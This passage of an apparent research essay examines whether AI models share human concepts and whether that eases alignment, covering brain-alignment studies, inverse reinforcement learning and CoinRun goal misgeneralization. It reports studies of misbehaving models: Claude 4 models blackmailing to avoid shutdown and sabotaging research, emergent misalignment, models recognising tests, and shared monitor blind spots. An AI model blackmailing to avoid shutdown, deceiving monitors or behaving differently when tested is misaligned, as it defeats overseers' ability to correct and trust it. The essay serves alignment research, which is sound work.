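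Fine-tuning to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of how closely a model matched people. Larger models and models with more training data also matched people better, but neither size nor amount of data was a significant predictor once the analysis accounted for other properties. GPT-5.4 matched people less closely than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. Studdiford and colleagues could not test whether the variety of the training data mattered, because developers rarely document it.

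The comparison used the models' answers, not their activations, so instruction tuning may have made models better at answering the question without changing their concepts much. The match was closer for concrete objects and typical members of a category, and worse for words with several meanings. This is discouraging for concepts such as harm or consent, which are abstract and have disputed boundaries.

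Training directly on human judgements has also had limited success so far. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports accuracies of 56.8, 57.0 and 56.2 per cent for tuned models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The larger models were closer to human judgements before tuning but ended with about the same accuracy. This limit might not last, since the training used only about 2 per cent of the available judgements and a single dominant dimension for each.

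Any such score simplifies what it measures. As *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes, the psychologist Amos Tversky found in the 1970s that human judgements of similarity depend on context and on the order of comparison. People may judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

Researchers also compare models with human brains. They give people and a model the same text, fit a linear map from the model's activations to the recorded brain activity, and test how well the map predicts new recordings. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 such studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that they support the Platonic hypothesis overall.

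The individual results are more mixed. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, but in one of them the advantage shrank or reversed after the researchers controlled for the number of activations. Models trained on 100 million words did nearly as well as models trained on billions. Tuning on many kinds of instructions improved predictions by 6 per cent on average in one comparison, but another found no significant benefit among models of the same size.

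Later work suggests that the effect of size levels off early. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, and only models with 1 billion did clearly worse. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also found no systematic gain from about 7 to 14 billion parameters. The shared information seems to matter for language, since *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) found that removing it made models worse at linguistic tasks.

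But predicting brain activity is a weak test of meaning. The map fitted between the model's representation and the brain's can undo many of the differences between them. Also, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" would predict the same recordings from anyone who believed the camera.

### Moral concepts

The evidence about objects may not apply to concepts such as honesty and goodness. In a study covered in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues, Meek and colleagues fine-tuned language models either on a benchmark of ethical questions or on brain recordings of people making moral judgements. Neither kind of training consistently improved the models' match with brain activity or their performance on the task. This result doesn't show how closely the models' moral concepts already matched human ones.

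Moral concepts may also be less universal than physical ones. Human moral instincts probably evolved among social primates that cooperated in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and an intelligent species with a different social life might not share them. A language model, however, learns from a vast amount of human moral argument, and one can understand a moral concept without having the instincts behind it. The greater worry is that the model's concept of goodness, like the classifier's concept of an apple, agrees with people's judgments in familiar cases but not in the cases a powerful optimizer would find.

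Natural latents give only limited reason to expect that a shared representation has the meaning people give it. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the moral judgements of two communities. If both condemn murder, we can learn that from either X₁ or X₂. But if they disagree about eating meat or assisted dying, we cannot work out one community's view on those questions from the other's. There may then be no natural latent that settles the contested cases, and a model could represent each community's view accurately without having a single concept of what is right.

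Some moral concepts are easier than others to separate from similar concepts. To separate honesty from sounding honest, developers can collect statements that convinced people at the time but were later found to be lies, although this misses lies that no one detects. No instrument or later discovery could supply labels that separate goodness from what people would approve of after careful thought, and philosophers disagree about whether the two differ at all.

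Similarity judgements would not reveal such differences. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words and found similar patterns, which suggests that the method works for some abstract concepts. But a model could place "honest" close to "sincere" and far from "cruel", as people do, and still classify a technically true but misleading answer as honest.

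## Whether better-determined concepts make a model easier to align

Suppose that broad training gave every capable model nearly the same concept of honesty, and that this concept matched the human one. According to premise 5, developers could then reuse what they had learned about one model when studying the next. They would know what to look for in an audit and could use a few examples to show a model which concept they meant, but they would still have to make the model act on that concept.

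### Tools that carry over between models

Interpretability researchers repeat much of their work for each new model. If models shared their concepts, someone who had found how one model represents honesty could find the same concept in another by fitting a map between the two models' representations, as researchers have already done for some probes and steering vectors. This would save the most effort for concepts that take a lot of work to label.

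The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who read only a model's text may therefore miss more of what leads to its behaviour.

But reading a model's activations does not always require concepts shared with other models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate reader for each model. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output.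 The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. The method works only if human language can express what is in the activations, so for this purpose a match with human concepts matters more than agreement between models.

The larger problem is that a model can represent something without its behaviour depending on it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When a sentence before each question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. Suppressing a single feature related to refusal raised it to 93 per cent. Suppressing a feature cannot supply the answers, so the model must still have had the information it needed.

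Withholding an answer may be desirable in this case, but a model could also represent a statement as false and still assert it. Steering LLaMA towards truthfulness made its answers only slightly more accurate.

Developers could try to close this gap by rewarding a model whenever a probe classifies its activations as honest. Training would then favour anything that raises the probe's score. The resulting model might score well without being honest, just as the image classifier's ideal apple did not look like an apple.

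### Audits and shared errors

If the same concepts recur in every model, auditors can compile a list of warning signs. Researchers at OpenAI found one possible sign while studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. A set of "misaligned persona" features became more active in such models and could distinguish them from well-behaved ones. The researchers propose checking for these features as an early warning of misbehaviour.

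The same uniformity makes errors harder to catch. Suppose two monitors each miss 5 per cent of deceptive actions. If their errors are independent, both miss only one deceptive action in 400. If they rely on the same flawed concept of deception, they miss the same actions, so the second monitor adds nothing. A method of deceiving one model could also work on the others. Usama and Chang's finding that models' representations were more alike on questions most of them got wrong gives some reason to worry about shared errors.

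A defender of premise 5 could reply that developers would have to discover a shared flaw only once, and might then repair it in every model. But a common way to notice an error is to see two models disagree, and a flaw they share doesn't make them disagree.

### Indicating a concept with a few examples

Better-determined concepts could also let a model learn what people mean from fewer examples. Suppose a model has 1,000 candidate concepts and each labelled example rules out half of those remaining. Ten examples are enough to identify the intended concept, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the model instead treated every way of dividing 1,000 cases into two groups as equally likely, labels for ten cases would reveal nothing about the other 990.

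This argument works only if there are few candidates, and there could be many even if each is well determined. In the diamond case, the intended concept and its rival could be equally precise in every model. A more capable model may even have more candidates, since a weaker one might have no concept of what people would believe.

The examples must therefore come from situations where the candidates differ, including when the aim is to identify a goal.

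### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function assigns a value to each state, or to each action the agent can take in that state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that can affect behaviour. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same goal. But behaviour in a single environment can also fit reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

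Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the environments needs only a small, logarithmic number of them to remove this second kind of ambiguity. Suppose, for example, that an agent values place A at 1, place C at 0 and place B at 0.3, and the observer knows only that B's value lies between the other two. The observer builds an environment with two doors. The first leads to B, and the second leads to A with probability q and to C otherwise. With q = 0.5, the agent chooses the second door, so B is worth less than 0.5. With q = 0.25, it chooses the first, so B is worth more than 0.25. Each environment can halve the range of possible values, so ten are enough to determine the value of B to within one part in a thousand.

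An observer usually can't build whatever environment they like. Amin and Singh show that when the observer must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step works nearly as well as the best possible selection. Some ambiguity may remain if the list is too limited. The observer also has to assume that the agent has some preferences, because a constant reward makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour in any environment.

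Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that choose partly at random, taking better actions more often. For any function v of the states, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′, with the sum running over all s′. The discount factor γ measures how much the agent values the future, and λ measures how random its choices are. With ten states and four actions, the reward function has 40 unknown values, but the behaviour supplies only 30 independent ones. The remaining ten are the free values of v.

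This ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive in itself or because of where it leads. Suppose a person takes the train to the seaside on 73 per cent of days and otherwise stays at home, which has a reward of zero. They might enjoy the seaside, which has a reward of 10, worth 9 at the time of the choice because γ is 0.9. Or they might enjoy the train ride, which has an immediate reward of 9. With λ = 9, both explanations predict 73 per cent. If γ fell to 0.5, the seaside would be worth 5 at the time of the choice, so someone who liked the seaside would go on 64 per cent of days, while someone who liked the train ride would still go on 73 per cent.

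Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Unlike Amin and Singh, they also recover its scale, because they assume that the observer knows λ. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not different enough if a reward that differs by more than a constant would produce the same behaviour in both. Observing behaviour in ten towns with the same train journey would reveal no more about the reward than observing it in one.

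Both results assume that the agent pursues the same reward everywhere and does so optimally, apart from the randomness that Cao and colleagues allow. The observer must also know the possible states and how actions lead from one to another. These assumptions are doubtful for a trained language model. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, and the observer's list of states leaves out this distinction, the model could behave well in every test and quite differently afterwards. The recovered reward also applies only to the states on the list. If those states record only what a camera shows, more environments will not reveal whether an agent values the diamond itself.

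### The CoinRun experiment

A similar ambiguity arises when developers choose the reward and an agent has to learn a goal from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent could still play well, but it generally pursued the wrong goal, ignoring the coin and running to the end.

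The training levels varied in other ways. A computer generated them with many arrangements of obstacles, and a later replication used 100,000 of them. This variation taught the agent to cope with unfamiliar levels, but it did not favour "get the coin" over "go right", because both earned the same reward in every level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, which would be 2,000 in a set of 100,000, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably in the test. Placing it at random more often helped further.

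In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins in the rest of it. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A few training cases that separate two goals may therefore be enough in one task but not in another.

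A single agent can learn more than one mistaken goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 attempts in which it got that far, so its actions fitted the goal "go right" better than "reach the wall". Neither part had learned to value the coin, and the two had learned different substitutes for it.

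*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned the intended goal with less help. After ordinary training, it continued to learn in levels with the coin in other places, but received no information about rewards. The agent could learn from those levels that the coin and the end of the level were separate, but not which one mattered, so its preference for the coin must have come from the algorithm or from the people who designed it.

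These agents learned a single game from scratch. A language model already has concepts of coins, goals and honesty when alignment training begins, so it might need fewer examples, provided that those examples pick out the right concept.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment suggests that a few examples can invoke a broad concept. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user also changed its answers to unrelated questions, which sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples requested insecure code for a computer security class.

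The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference must come from what the code implied about the intentions behind it. The coding examples contain nothing about enslaving anyone, so the most likely explanation is that pretraining had already linked various kinds of bad conduct, and the narrow training made all of them more likely.

The OpenAI experiments support this explanation. Steering a model towards one of the misaligned persona directions increased misbehaviour, and steering away from that direction reduced it. A small amount of further training could reverse emergent misalignment, even with data unrelated to the original task. It would be surprising if so little unrelated data could remove thousands of separately learned bad habits.

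Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. On this account, training examples act partly as evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. This would make alignment easier when the examples suggest a good character and harder when they accidentally suggest a bad one, as with the model trained on insecure code.

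A model's earlier training also affects which concept it learns from the alignment examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, after pretraining but before alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents covered. The alignment examples evidently did not determine the values on their own. The earlier training narrowed the choice because the documents described the model's values, so this is not evidence that a wider range of unrelated data would have done the same.

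### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training has often covered few environments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced being shut down. Nearly all of the models' training in good behaviour had used conversations with a user, and it had not fully carried over to these scenarios, in which the model worked on its own with tools such as email.

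Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to tendencies left over from pretraining. They suggest that when training gives too little guidance, a model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. In many of them, the AI turns against people. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. A model that has learned a suitable concept of good conduct can thus still act on a different concept that the situation evokes.

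They then compared several kinds of additional training for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3 |
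| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so these examples resemble the tests much less than the others do. Yet they worked as well as a dataset about 28 times as large made of dilemmas similar to the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on the similar dilemmas improved the test results without a comparable improvement in the audit.

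This is some of the best evidence that a small number of examples can point to a general concept. The model could apply what it learned from giving advice when it acted itself, presumably because pretraining had connected the two. But the advice had to express the intended principle clearly, not just be about ethics. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

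Changing the model's expectations about AI helped too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which targeted the test scenarios. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and similar improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. They had learned a description of good character without fully applying it to themselves.

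Kutasov and colleagues also varied the training environments by adding tool descriptions and more diverse instructions to ordinary conversations about harmful requests, although the tools were never useful for the task. This produced a small but significant improvement on the tests. It may have helped because, as in CoinRun, the change varied a feature that had been constant throughout training, in this case the absence of tools.

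*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes that alignment training include decisions such as whether to escape human control or how to run the world if the chance arose, but warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Developers also cannot cover every situation, as OpenAI researchers acknowledge in their work on beneficial behaviour, so some of the desired conduct must always come from generalization.

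Training against known failures can generalize well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used during development, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This shows that training methods can carry over between models even if their internal coordinates do not match. But benchmarks can measure success on all ten problems. The researchers contrast them with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where human judgement may be wrong and nothing else reveals the error.

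Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This would not be expected if a concept formed in pretraining automatically governed every situation to which it applied. One possible explanation is that the model has a general concept of honesty, but training fails to connect it to actions outside the training contexts. Another is that the model has several narrower concepts, one for conversations and another for work with tools. Poor generalization is consistent with both explanations, but more varied pretraining might help only with the second.

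These experiments also do not test premise 5 directly, because none of them varied the breadth of pretraining. A direct test would pretrain some models on narrow corpora and others on broad corpora of the same size, measure how consistently each group represents a concept such as honesty, and give them all the same alignment training. If premise 5 is right, the models with the more consistent concept should behave more honestly in situations the alignment training did not cover.
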